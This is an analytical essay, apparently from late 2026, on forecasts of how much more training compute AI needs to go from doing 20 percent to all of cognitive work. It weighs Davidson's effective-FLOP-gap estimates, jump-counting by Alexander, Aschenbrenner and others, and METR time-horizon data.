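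The compute rows are probably too low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 22 times as much as GPT-4. Since its release in February 2025, developers have said little about the size of their training runs, but they have had the means to do larger ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives that figure per month and expects the Colossus 2 site to more than double it by the end of 2026. Three months at 40 such runs a month would be 120 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 orders of magnitude, slightly more than a full step. A run of that size would raise the figure for effective compute to about 1.2 steps.

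The time-horizon row uses METR's newest measurements, from November 2026. The previous set of tasks had become too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that anything above 16 hours was unreliable. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

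A 40-hour work week is 480 times GPT-4's 5 minutes. Fithian's flat stretch makes little difference to this comparison. Excluding progress between 2 and 30 minutes would shrink the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a factor of 13 (9 seconds to 2 minutes) and the remaining progress to a factor of 80 (30 minutes to 40 hours), which is still 1.7 steps.

ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI with 161 points. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top places by November, so the estimate of 1.5 steps is also slightly out of date.

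The models of late 2026 are further beyond GPT-4 in measured capability than the growth in training compute alone would suggest. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show where some of the difference came from. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was trained mainly by predicting more text, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about three times GPT-4's compute. GPT-5 followed six months later with a smaller training run, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes to a shift towards post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was still as large as the frontier's average gain in a year. The compute comparison covers only the final training runs, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

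The new post-training relied on reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. A model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more compute for each answer. OpenAI released the first of these "reasoning models", o1-preview, in September 2024.

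Progress sped up at about that time. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three: the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning puzzles with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. On METR's horizon, the best non-reasoning model had reached about 20 minutes by October 2024, a little over two doublings beyond GPT-4. The other seven or so doublings came in the following two years. Bigger training runs surely produced some of those, but they arrived together with longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

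*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that the model's horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The tasks were different from METR's, so the comparison is loose, but a work week is at least 60 times as long. Much of GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-4 seems to depend on the model having time to reason, use tools and correct its mistakes.

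Some people expected these methods to give either a more sudden gain or a shorter-lived one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought scaling up reinforcement learning might raise horizons to 8 hours by that August. He instead found progress perhaps 50 percent faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

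The gains are uneven, however, because the method works best where a program can mark the answers. The benchmarks and METR's original tasks are mostly of that kind, but METR's November update also included work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one exercise in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of them useful. GPT-3 and GPT-4 would surely have failed too, so there is not yet any step to measure on this kind of work.

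## Reasoning from one model generation to full automation

Davidson and Alexander both reasoned from a single jump between GPT models. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the longer jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to forecast when AGI might arrive.

### How many jumps fit into the gap

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson first estimated two jumps of 2.5 orders of magnitude each, or 5 in total, then cut the total to 4, or about 2 per jump. He made the cut mainly because of DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, the rule that training data should grow in proportion to model size. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens of text per parameter, far too few by this rule, so a better-balanced run could have produced an equally good model with less compute. The same visible improvement would then correspond to a smaller increase in compute. Davidson did not calculate how much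 smaller, but took off a round order of magnitude, partly because he expected developers to find still better ways of scaling.

Davidson wrote that a gap of 1 or 8 orders of magnitude would not surprise him either. The table converts all three figures into jumps, counting each jump first as 2 orders of magnitude (training compute alone) and then as 3 (training compute plus better algorithms).

| Size of the gap | Jumps of 2 OOMs | Jumps of 3 OOMs |
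|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 OOMs | 2 | 1.3 |
| 8 OOMs | 4 | 2.7 |

Alexander's conclusion that the gap is wider than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 rules out the first row and is consistent with the other two. Measured in effective compute, his lower bound rises from 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. Davidson's best guess still exceeds it by one order of magnitude.

Davidson's own count is just as sensitive to the choice of jump. Suppose someone shares his feeling that two more improvements would do it, but has the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in mind, at 3.2 orders of magnitude. The gap comes to 6.4, about 250 times wider than his estimate. (The Chinchilla discount presumably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI could already use the finding when it trained GPT-4.)

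### Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He put GPT-2's abilities at roughly a preschooler's level and GPT-4's, four years later, at a smart high-school student's, and he expected a second jump of that size by 2027. The abstract for a talk he gave that September lists the trends behind this forecast (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Compute would add about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms would add another half. The third trend was "unhobbling", which means changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that works through a task by itself.

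Over four years, those two trends add up to 4 orders of magnitude. The earlier jump was larger, about 5.7 if one adds Davidson's 2.5 for GPT-2 to GPT-3 to the 3.2 for GPT-3 to GPT-4. A second jump of equal size would therefore require unhobbling to make up the difference.

Aschenbrenner's AGI is also a narrower target than Davidson's. In the passage quoted in Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he expects models to be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That is only one occupation, but it is important because AI that can do it can help build its successors.

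With a year to go, most of the jump he predicted has happened. He predicted a jump of two model generations, and by METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI has advanced since GPT-4 by 1.5 to 1.8 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It is less clear whether this progress has brought AGI as he defines it. GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person a week, but METR's researchers found no use for the AI tests that models designed for them, and designing such tests is an ordinary part of an AI researcher's job.

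*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile by Stephen Witt that lists predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay that have come true: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the American defence budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, traditional software firms are struggling, and AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. Only the last prediction is about what AI can do, and outperforming people with PhDs at set tasks is easier than replacing them at work.

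Aschenbrenner has since made bolder claims. According to Faisal's *AI Is Now Building Itself* (2026), he argued in a 24 November letter to investors that AI has begun to accelerate its own development and that roughly three years of progress could happen in 2027. He runs a hedge fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in these claims.

Another well-known forecast for 2027 is running somewhat late. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the imagined pace. They raised that estimate to about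 75 percent in July. At 65 percent, AI would automate coding in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in the middle of 2029.

METR's November results have led people to revise their timelines again. Mowshowitz (2026) describes several revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but notes that many sceptics remain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. So AGI by the end of 2027 looks early even to some of the people who took the idea most seriously, but the evidence doesn't exclude it.

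### Five jumps, two jumps or 2.3

The number of GPT jumps needed to reach transformative AI depends heavily on how much compute counts as one jump, as an exchange from May 2023 shows. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, had published a forecast of transformative AI, which he defined mainly as world economic growth of more than 30 percent in a year. In the comments, Thomas Larsen, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, converted the forecast into GPT jumps. Training GPT-4 had taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, and Barnett's curve for transformative AI seemed to peak at about 10³⁵. At 2 orders of magnitude per jump, that put transformative AI five jumps beyond GPT-4. Larsen thought this was far too many and that two jumps, or 4 orders of magnitude, was a more reasonable guess.

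Barnett replied that the curve was an upper bound and that his own estimate centred on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. He also thought the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute than 2. Seven orders of magnitude would then be about 2.3 jumps, which he said agreed with his intuition.

| Estimate | Distance beyond GPT-4 | Jumps of 2 OOMs | Jumps of 3 OOMs |
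|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's curve, as Larsen read it | 10 OOMs | **5** | 3.3 |
| Barnett's own median | 7 OOMs | 3.5 | **2.3** |
| Larsen's own guess | 4 OOMs | **2** | 1.3 |

The two men used the figures in bold. About half of the difference between 5 and 2.3 comes from the change of unit, and the other half from Barnett's lower estimate of the compute. The unit also obscures a disagreement, because Barnett's 2.3 and Larsen's 2 look nearly the same even though Barnett's median requires a thousand times as much effective compute.

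These distances all start at GPT-4, which was well short of doing 20 percent of cognitive work, the point where Davidson's gap begins. They therefore also include the progress needed to reach that point, so Larsen's 4 orders of magnitude imply a narrower gap than Davidson's 4.

### What "better" measures

Alexander's argument works only if one improvement can meaningfully be called "larger" than another, and the two obvious meanings of "larger" both cause problems.

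If a larger improvement means a larger gain in task coverage, then going from 20 to 100 percent is certainly larger, since it adds 80 percentage points while GPT-4 added at most a few. But then there is no reason to think that it takes more compute. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took 2.5 orders of magnitude more compute and barely raised coverage, which Davidson put at still below 1 percent in 2023. A smaller increase in compute might raise coverage a great deal in another range.

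If a "larger improvement" instead means a larger gain in effective compute, then larger improvements take more compute by definition. But Alexander set out to show that going from 20 to 100 percent is the larger improvement, so his argument can't assume it.

He presumably had a third meaning in mind, something like general ability, which people can sense without knowing how many FLOP a model took or how many jobs it can do. Time horizons are a rough attempt to measure this. By that measure, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about five doublings, but nobody knows what horizons AI would need to do 20 or 100 percent of cognitive work, so the ones used here are invented. If AI could do a fifth of cognitive work with a horizon of one working day, and all of it with a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the gap would be eight doublings, or 1.6 jumps. The gap would be 1.1 jumps if it ran from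 a week to a year, and 2.3 if it ran from a day to a decade.

The intuition has some support, since most plausible placements of the endpoints make the gap at least as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the margin is small, and it depends more on where one assumes the endpoints are than on evidence from GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Aschenbrenner's scale of human ages has a similar weakness. GPT-4's abilities don't match those of any one age. It passed the bar exam, which no high-school student could do, yet by METR's curve it would fail about 85 percent of tasks that take a skilled person 40 minutes. Human development also gives no basis for predicting what would follow high school after another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, because people don't keep developing at that rate for another 13 years.

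### Whether equal multiples bring equal gains

Counting jumps also assumes that a hundredfold increase in compute improves AI about as much from one starting level as from another. This is roughly true of some measures within the range researchers have tested. Davidson notes that a hundredfold increase in training compute tended to raise scores on large collections of benchmarks by 10 to 40 percent, which is steady progress, though not at a constant rate.

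*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* finds a similar regularity in METR's data, where ten times the training compute was associated with about five times the time horizon. The title includes "kind of" because newer models also had better algorithms, and the graph can't separate the two effects. The rule has held up poorly. By this rule, going from GPT-4's 5 minutes to a 40-hour week would have taken nearly 4 orders of magnitude more training compute, but even three months on one of the largest data centres of late 2026 would provide only about 2.

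Better algorithms cause a subtler problem. Davidson treats an improved algorithm as a fixed multiplier, so one that is worth three times the compute on a small run is worth three times on a large one. An outside reviewer of a draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought that the multiplier itself grows with scale. The example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text, to transformers, the kind behind every GPT model. From published scaling results the reviewer derived:

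LSTM compute ÷ C₀ = (transformer compute ÷ C₀)^1.18

Here C₀, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, is the compute at which the two designs perform equally well. The formula gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a given transformer, which is about 8 times the transformer's compute at GPT-3's scale and about 17 times at GPT-4's. If other advances behave like this one, the gain measured from an advance at small scale understates its gain at large scale. The reviewer calculated that between 10²⁴ and 10³⁶ FLOP this one advance would make Davidson's method undercount by a factor of about 150.

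Task coverage would rise unevenly with compute even if ability rose evenly. Both Davidson and the reviewer use roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as water rising over it. If the area of land represents pay and its height represents the compute AI needs to do the work, the effective FLOP gap is how far the water must rise from flooding a fifth of the land to covering the highest peak.

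Suppose AI can do 20 percent of cognitive work at 10²⁸ FLOP, 80 percent at 10²⁹ and all of it only at 10³². The gap between the 20 percent and 100 percent thresholds is 4 orders of magnitude. The first tenfold increase covers 60 percent of the work, and the remaining thousandfold increase covers the last 20 percent. A jump of 2 orders of magnitude would look dramatic if it began at 10²⁸, but the same jump from 10³⁰ would add at most 20 percent and look like stagnation. Someone who had seen only the early progress could not tell from it how much more compute full automation would take.

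### One domain or all of them

The reviewer's main objection concerns evidence about how quickly AI improves *within* one domain, such as Davidson's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3. The reviewer doubted that any of this evidence was relevant, because the gap depends on how much harder the hardest work is for AI than the easiest. AI had already passed the best humans in some domains before it began to be useful in others, so we can learn little about the spread between domains from how fast AI improves within one.

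The error could go in either direction. The range of human skill in a domain can be much wider than the range that anyone pays for. Only the very best Go players make a living from the game, so the compute needed to go from beginner to champion is a poor guide to the compute needed for paid work. On the other hand, a single domain leaves out all the work that is harder for AI than anything in it.

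Davidson partly concedes this. He treats the GPT comparison as an underestimate, because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in every valuable one. But he thinks the problem is much less serious for language than for Go, since the full range of cognitive tasks "isn't that much broader than language-based tasks". Allowing for this, he thinks the within-domain evidence suggests a soft lower bound of 4 orders of magnitude and a very tentative best guess of 5.

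The reply is right that most office work passes through language. Contracts, diagnoses and marketing plans are all delivered as text, but the text doesn't show the months of meetings and failed attempts that may have gone into it. Two "language-based" tasks can therefore differ enormously in how much training they require. Progress since then supports the reviewer on this point, because models that can complete a week of programming still do poorly at some research work that also ends in a written document.

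The reviewer also objected to how Davidson used the lower bound. If one kind of evidence puts the gap at more than 4 and another at more than 1, the gap is more than 4, and averaging the two makes no sense. Davidson's overall guess of about 4 is the same as the soft lower bound he took from the language models and Go. He had some reason to guess that low, because he also gave weight to an argument that firms will find it hard to automate jobs piece by piece, which would narrow the gap. But anyone who accepts the bound and sets that argument aside should expect a gap wider than 4.

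### Judging systems far below us

All these arguments rely on someone's impression of how much better one model is than another. Davidson worries in a footnote that people may be worse at noticing differences in intelligence between systems much dumber than themselves than between systems near their own level. For example, a chess grandmaster may see no difference between a beginner and a good player, even though a novice can.

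If he is right, the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was larger than it seemed. The gap between AI that does 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that does all of it lies much nearer to human level, where people see differences clearly, so it would contain fewer than the 5 jumps Davidson guessed. The same bias would weaken Alexander's claim that this gap is the larger of the two.

Other biases have the opposite effect. Much of what users noticed in GPT-4 was its tuning, which made it more obliging, and they could easily mistake this for greater ability. If ability improved less than it seemed to, full automation would take more improvements of that size. It is hard to say which bias is stronger, and a person can't correct for either by examining the models more closely.

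The estimates also come out at about two jumps suspiciously often. Davidson thought that two GPT-2-to-GPT-3 jumps would lead from 20 percent to 100. Larsen thought that two jumps would lead from GPT-4 to transformative AI, and Barnett's intuition was that 2.3 would be enough. Aschenbrenner's repeat of GPT-2 to GPT-4 is also two jumps. These estimates have different starting points and endpoints, and their jumps range from 2 to about 3 orders of magnitude. People may simply guess "about two more" when a goal seems clearly further away than the next model but not unimaginably far off. That would make their agreement weak evidence about compute.

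### Getting there with other methods

The reviewer who thought Davidson might be underestimating the gap also thought AI might cross it much sooner than he expected. These views are compatible because the gap could be larger if progress continues to come from more effective compute, but AI could cross it sooner if progress comes from somewhere else.

Before GPT-4 came out, the reviewer gave chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as an example of the kind of trick that might push AI "rapidly over the finish line in the next few years". It seemed to be a qualitative change, like the difference between a person's snap judgement and careful reasoning. Studies of algorithmic efficiency would miss it because they measure how much less compute it takes to reach an old result, while chain-of-thought let the same model do something new.

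Much of that has happened with the reasoning models. On the loose comparison available, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is at least 60 times as long when it can reason and use tools as when it must answer immediately. That is about six doublings, more than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. This gain also seems to support Larsen's objection that Barnett's forecast assumed AI would learn mainly by imitating people. Larsen expected developers to move on to something more efficient.

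Four years after the review, AI still can't do all cognitive work, and its gains have been largest on tasks where a program can check the answer. A method that helps most with the tasks AI already found easiest lets it do more of the easier work but still not the hardest tasks.

A better method doesn't necessarily narrow the gap either. Writing about new kinds of AI in general, Alexander argued that a breakthrough might give better results for fewer FLOP without changing how many times more FLOP the harder tasks take. If reasoning cuts the compute needed for both 20 and 100 percent of tasks to a hundredth, AI reaches both sooner, but the gap between them is still 4 orders of magnitude. The gap narrows only if reasoning helps more with the hard tasks. It seems to do so for long software projects, because a model that must answer at once can hardly attempt them. There is less sign of this for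 work that depends on judgement.

Davidson's framework could account for part of this. It included an option for developers to use less compute to train an AI system and more to run it, for example by letting it think for longer, but he left this option off by default. The reviewer urged him to turn it on because the results were very sensitive to it, and estimated that the extra running compute could replace up to about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute. That is roughly one GPT-3-to-GPT-4 jump, or three quarters of Davidson's gap.

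One could also keep the original scale by counting every gain from reasoning as effective compute. On METR's measure, AI has advanced 1.8 jumps since GPT-4. At 3.2 orders of magnitude per jump, that would be nearly 6 orders of magnitude, of which compute and ordinary algorithmic progress account for about 3. This scale fits past progress, but half of the total comes from methods that no projection of chips and budgets in early 2023 would have included. Anyone forecasting when AI will cover the remaining distance also has to guess at the next such method.

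## Other evidence on how much more training full automation needs

Davidson based his estimate of 4 orders of magnitude only partly on the comparison between GPT models. He also considered benchmark scores, Go ratings, chimpanzee brains and the practical difficulty of automating half a job. Individually, these would put the gap anywhere from half an order of magnitude to about 8 orders of magnitude.

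### The most the gap could be

The gap can't be wider than the distance from the AI that already exists to AI that does everything. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's median for training AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He took Cotra's 10³⁵ and added one order of magnitude, because he thinks AGI is harder to build than transformative AI. The largest training run at the time, which he believed was the one for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

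10³⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹, or 11.5 orders of magnitude

He rounds this to 12. His online summary prints 7.5 for the same two inputs, which must be a slip.

The AI of 2022 was also a long way from doing 20 percent of cognitive work. Davidson judged, from reading papers on scaling and trying out GPT-2 and GPT-3, that even a training run 300 times larger, at 10²⁷ FLOP, would not produce AI that could do that much. This lowers the cap to 9.

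He tried a second route through money. Market estimates suggested that the value AI adds was doubling every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold over the same period, so each doubling of value went with one order of magnitude of compute. Suppose, generously, that the AI of 2022 could add $500 billion a year, or 1 percent of the world's pay. Reaching 20 percent takes 4.3 more doublings, which puts the lower threshold at about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson says "more than 3 × 10²⁸", and that caps the gap at 7.5. (Perhaps this is where the stray 7.5 in the summary came from.)

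The answer depends heavily on the starting value. If it is $50 billion, within the range of market estimates Davidson cites elsewhere, reaching 20 percent takes 7.6 doublings. The threshold then rises to about 10³² FLOP and the gap shrinks to 4, which is his best guess. Davidson says he doesn't know how reliable the market estimates are, so the match does little to support that guess.

The upper limit on the gap has fallen since 2023. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since mid-2020, a training run of Grok-3's size with late-2026 algorithms would equal about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and current AI can still do less than 20 percent of tasks, the gap is at most 6.2 orders of magnitude. With Epoch AI's faster rate of sixfold a year, it is at most 4.3, barely above Davidson's estimate.

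However, the 10³⁶ estimate is shaky because it depends on Cotra's guess that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. According to a comment by David Schneider-Joseph, which Alexander relays in *Open Thread 422*, that guess came from comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, most of which had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. If AGI takes only 10³³, the upper limit on the gap falls to about 3.

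### Why some work may need far more training

Davidson expects some paid work to be much easier for AI to learn than other work, because tasks differ widely in how many human examples AI can learn from, how easily answers can be checked, and how reliable the work must be. Driving, for example, demands much higher reliability than drafting an email. He tried to estimate the size of this difference in difficulty in three ways.

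One estimate uses Cotra's horizon length, which is the amount of experience a model needs before it gets clear feedback, and is different from METR's time horizon. Suppose the horizon length is one second for some paid work and one year for AGI. A year has about 30 million seconds, so a model of the same size would need 7.5 orders of magnitude more training for AGI. Davidson thinks both horizon lengths are too extreme. Using ten seconds and one month instead gives a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude, and he settles on "more than 5".

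He gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept. One reason for doubt is that a model may not need to train on month-long tasks to do month-long work, if it can combine skills it learned from shorter ones.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden took OpenAI's published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, and grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He then plotted them against how well each model predicted text, extended the trends, and used scaling laws to estimate how much compute each further improvement in prediction would take.

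With straight trend lines, the first benchmark passes 90 percent about 4 orders of magnitude before the last. With S-shaped curves, which flatten as scores approach the maximum, the distance is about 5. Davidson adjusts this in three steps:

- Leaving out text completion, which is almost the same as GPT-3's training task, lowers the spread to about 4.
- The Chinchilla rule lowers it to about 3.
- Paid work is more varied than benchmarks, so he adds 2, for a total of about 5.

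The last step is a guess, but it goes in the right direction. Researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models, which narrows the range of difficulty. Finnveden's extrapolation also leaves out the hardest benchmark, ANLI, whose questions people wrote over three rounds to fool a language model. Even the full-sized GPT-3 had barely begun to improve on it, so there was no trend to extend. If ANLI were included, the last benchmark would presumably be solved later and the spread would be wider.

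The distance between the first and last benchmark is also hard to forecast because it depends on two individual benchmarks at the extremes. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* tested predictions of benchmark performance against later models. Average performance across many tasks was moderately predictable from compute, but performance on individual tasks was less so.

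Davidson's third comparison is between two systems of similar size: AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, with 139 million parameters, and GPT-1, with 117 million. Training AlphaStar took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training GPT-1 about 10¹⁹, a difference of 4.3 orders of magnitude. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement, playing against a league of other versions of itself, and got much less information from each operation than a model that gets feedback on every word it predicts. If some paid work needs training like AlphaStar's and other work only needs training like GPT-1's, the gap should be more than 4 orders of magnitude.

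The comparison with AlphaStar has held up the worst. Developers now apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned a great deal from text, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, so they don't need as much training as AlphaStar did for each new skill. The extra 4 orders of magnitude may apply to work that text hardly prepares a model for, but that is probably a smaller part of cognitive work than it seemed in 2022.

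Davidson concludes from the benchmarks and AlphaStar that the gap is more than 3, most likely about 5, and possibly as much as 8.

### Brains and Go ratings

Comparisons with people and animals give much smaller gaps. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. The *Takeoff speeds report* allows another factor of three for better "software", so the human brain counts as roughly ten times as powerful. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model ten times as large takes 100 times as much compute to train, or 2 orders of magnitude. Comparing how much computation each brain does while learning gives a factor of only ten, or 1 order of magnitude, because chimpanzees and humans learn for about the same length of time.

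The chimpanzee comparison assumes that a chimpanzee-level AI could do about 20 percent of cognitive work, which nobody knows to be true. Davidson also considers rats, because he thinks it's "not crazy" that they could do 20 percent if evolution had selected them for it. A rat's brain is about 3 orders of magnitude less powerful than a human's, counting both hardware and software. Under the Chinchilla rule, that gap implies 6 orders of magnitude more training, or 4.5 if based on lifetime learning and adjusted for humans' longer childhood. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, and from the two together he estimates about 3 orders of magnitude.

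Differences between people suggest a narrower gap still. After a few hours with studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. He then assumes that a 10 percent larger AI model would gain as much:

1. Making a model ten times as large takes about 24 increases of 10 percent, because 1.1²⁴ ≈ 10.
2. At 4.5 points each, those add up to about 110 IQ points.
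3. Training a model ten times as large takes about 100 times as much compute.
4. So 2 orders of magnitude of compute buy 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to an IQ of 155.

He thinks someone with an IQ of 45 could do less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks and someone with an IQ of 155 could do nearly all of them, so the gap would be 2. Narrowing the IQ range to 70 to 125 reduces the gap to 1. So does assuming that training grows only in proportion to brain size, since people with larger brains don't get longer childhoods. Both changes together reduce it to 0.5.

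In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer of Davidson's draft supports the second of those changes. Species with more neurons seem to take longer to learn. Cats, with 250 million cortical neurons, take about two weeks to reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, while humans, with 16.3 billion, take eight months. But the reviewer knows of no such pattern within a species, so the Chinchilla rule shouldn't apply to differences between people.

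The larger problem with the IQ calculation is that it extrapolates far beyond its data. Healthy adults' brains differ in volume by tens of percent, but Davidson extends the trend to a brain ten times as large, which he describes as extrapolating "heroically".

Go allows a firmer measurement because its players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's Go program by 300 to 700 points, so crossing the range from intermediate amateur to best player takes 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more compute. If the range starts just below professional level, it is half as wide and takes 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

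The main objection to all these figures is that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally, but it can only do arithmetic. Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, where he notes that people of low intelligence can do perhaps 20 percent of jobs, which would suggest a very small gap, but that AI in 2023 could already write coherent, well-spelled essays that many of those people couldn't.

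The reviewer pictures this as a chart. Tasks further to the right demand more intelligence from a person, and tasks higher up are harder for a machine than for a person intelligent enough to do them. Brain sizes and IQ measure only the distance from left to right, but AI has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right, which is further.

The same reasoning applies to the comparison with chimpanzees. If primate brains kept growing, the reviewer would expect them to overtake ours at nearly everything within about a factor of two in size, because they are built so similarly. AI is built differently, so it will probably become useful in many fields long before it overtakes people in all of them. The reviewer doesn't think this settles the matter, because an AI might be far enough ahead in some fields to work around its weaknesses in others, much as people outpace cheetahs by building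 cars.

### Why automation could arrive all at once

Davidson's other argument for a small gap is that firms may find it hard to automate only part of a job. An AI that writes a good presentation from a neatly formatted plan saves little time if someone first has to produce the plan in that format. Firms might therefore wait until AI can do nearly the whole job. By then AI may be close to doing other jobs too, because jobs share many subtasks.

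The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with a toy economy of 100 subtasks, where each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one by one in random order, but a firm can't automate any part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 subtasks.

No job can pass that test before AI has learned 80 subtasks. Every job must have passed it by the time AI has learned 90, because at most ten of those can be subtasks the job doesn't need. All the jobs therefore open up to automation within a stretch of ten subtasks. To see how sudden the change is, suppose that each job does without a random ten subtasks and that all the subtasks in a job take equal time:

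| Subtasks AI can do | Jobs open to automation | Share of all work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | almost none | almost none |
| 85 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 87 | 12% | 11% |
| 88 | 34% | 31% |
| 89 | 71% | 63% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

AI reaches 20 percent of work between the 87th and 88th subtasks, and 90 percent by the 90th. Without the practical barrier, it would have reached 20 percent at the 20th subtask.

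If the subtasks are spread evenly over 8 orders of magnitude of compute, the barrier narrows the gap from 6.4 orders of magnitude to about 1. The gap narrows because AI starts doing useful work only after most of that increase in compute, not because it reaches 100 percent any sooner.

How much the gap narrows depends on where the barrier is. If firms can start automating a job when AI can do half of its subtasks, AI reaches 20 percent of work at about the 49th subtask and the gap is about 4. The random order also matters, because it spreads AI's abilities evenly over all jobs, so they all pass the barrier at nearly the same time. Real progress has been uneven, with programming far ahead of work that depends on judgement, so firms would be able to start automating some jobs long before others.

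Davidson's definitions strengthen the effect, because under them AI can readily perform a task only if organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. With longer to reorganise, firms could automate more jobs piece by piece. The reviewer wanted Davidson to model such delays separately instead of treating them as a narrower gap, because both shorten the transition but events during it may look completely different.

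### From eight considerations to one number

Davidson gave each consideration a weight from 1 to 5:

| Consideration | What he takes from it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirements for AGI | An upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | A tighter upper limit | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between kinds of task | More than 3, best guess 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task (GPT models and Go) | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
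| Animal brains | Best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | Best guess 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | A smaller gap | 4 |

He says he based his overall guess of 4 partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. The five rows with a usable number average 4.2 with these weights, counting "more than 5" as 5 and "2 to 3" as 2.5.

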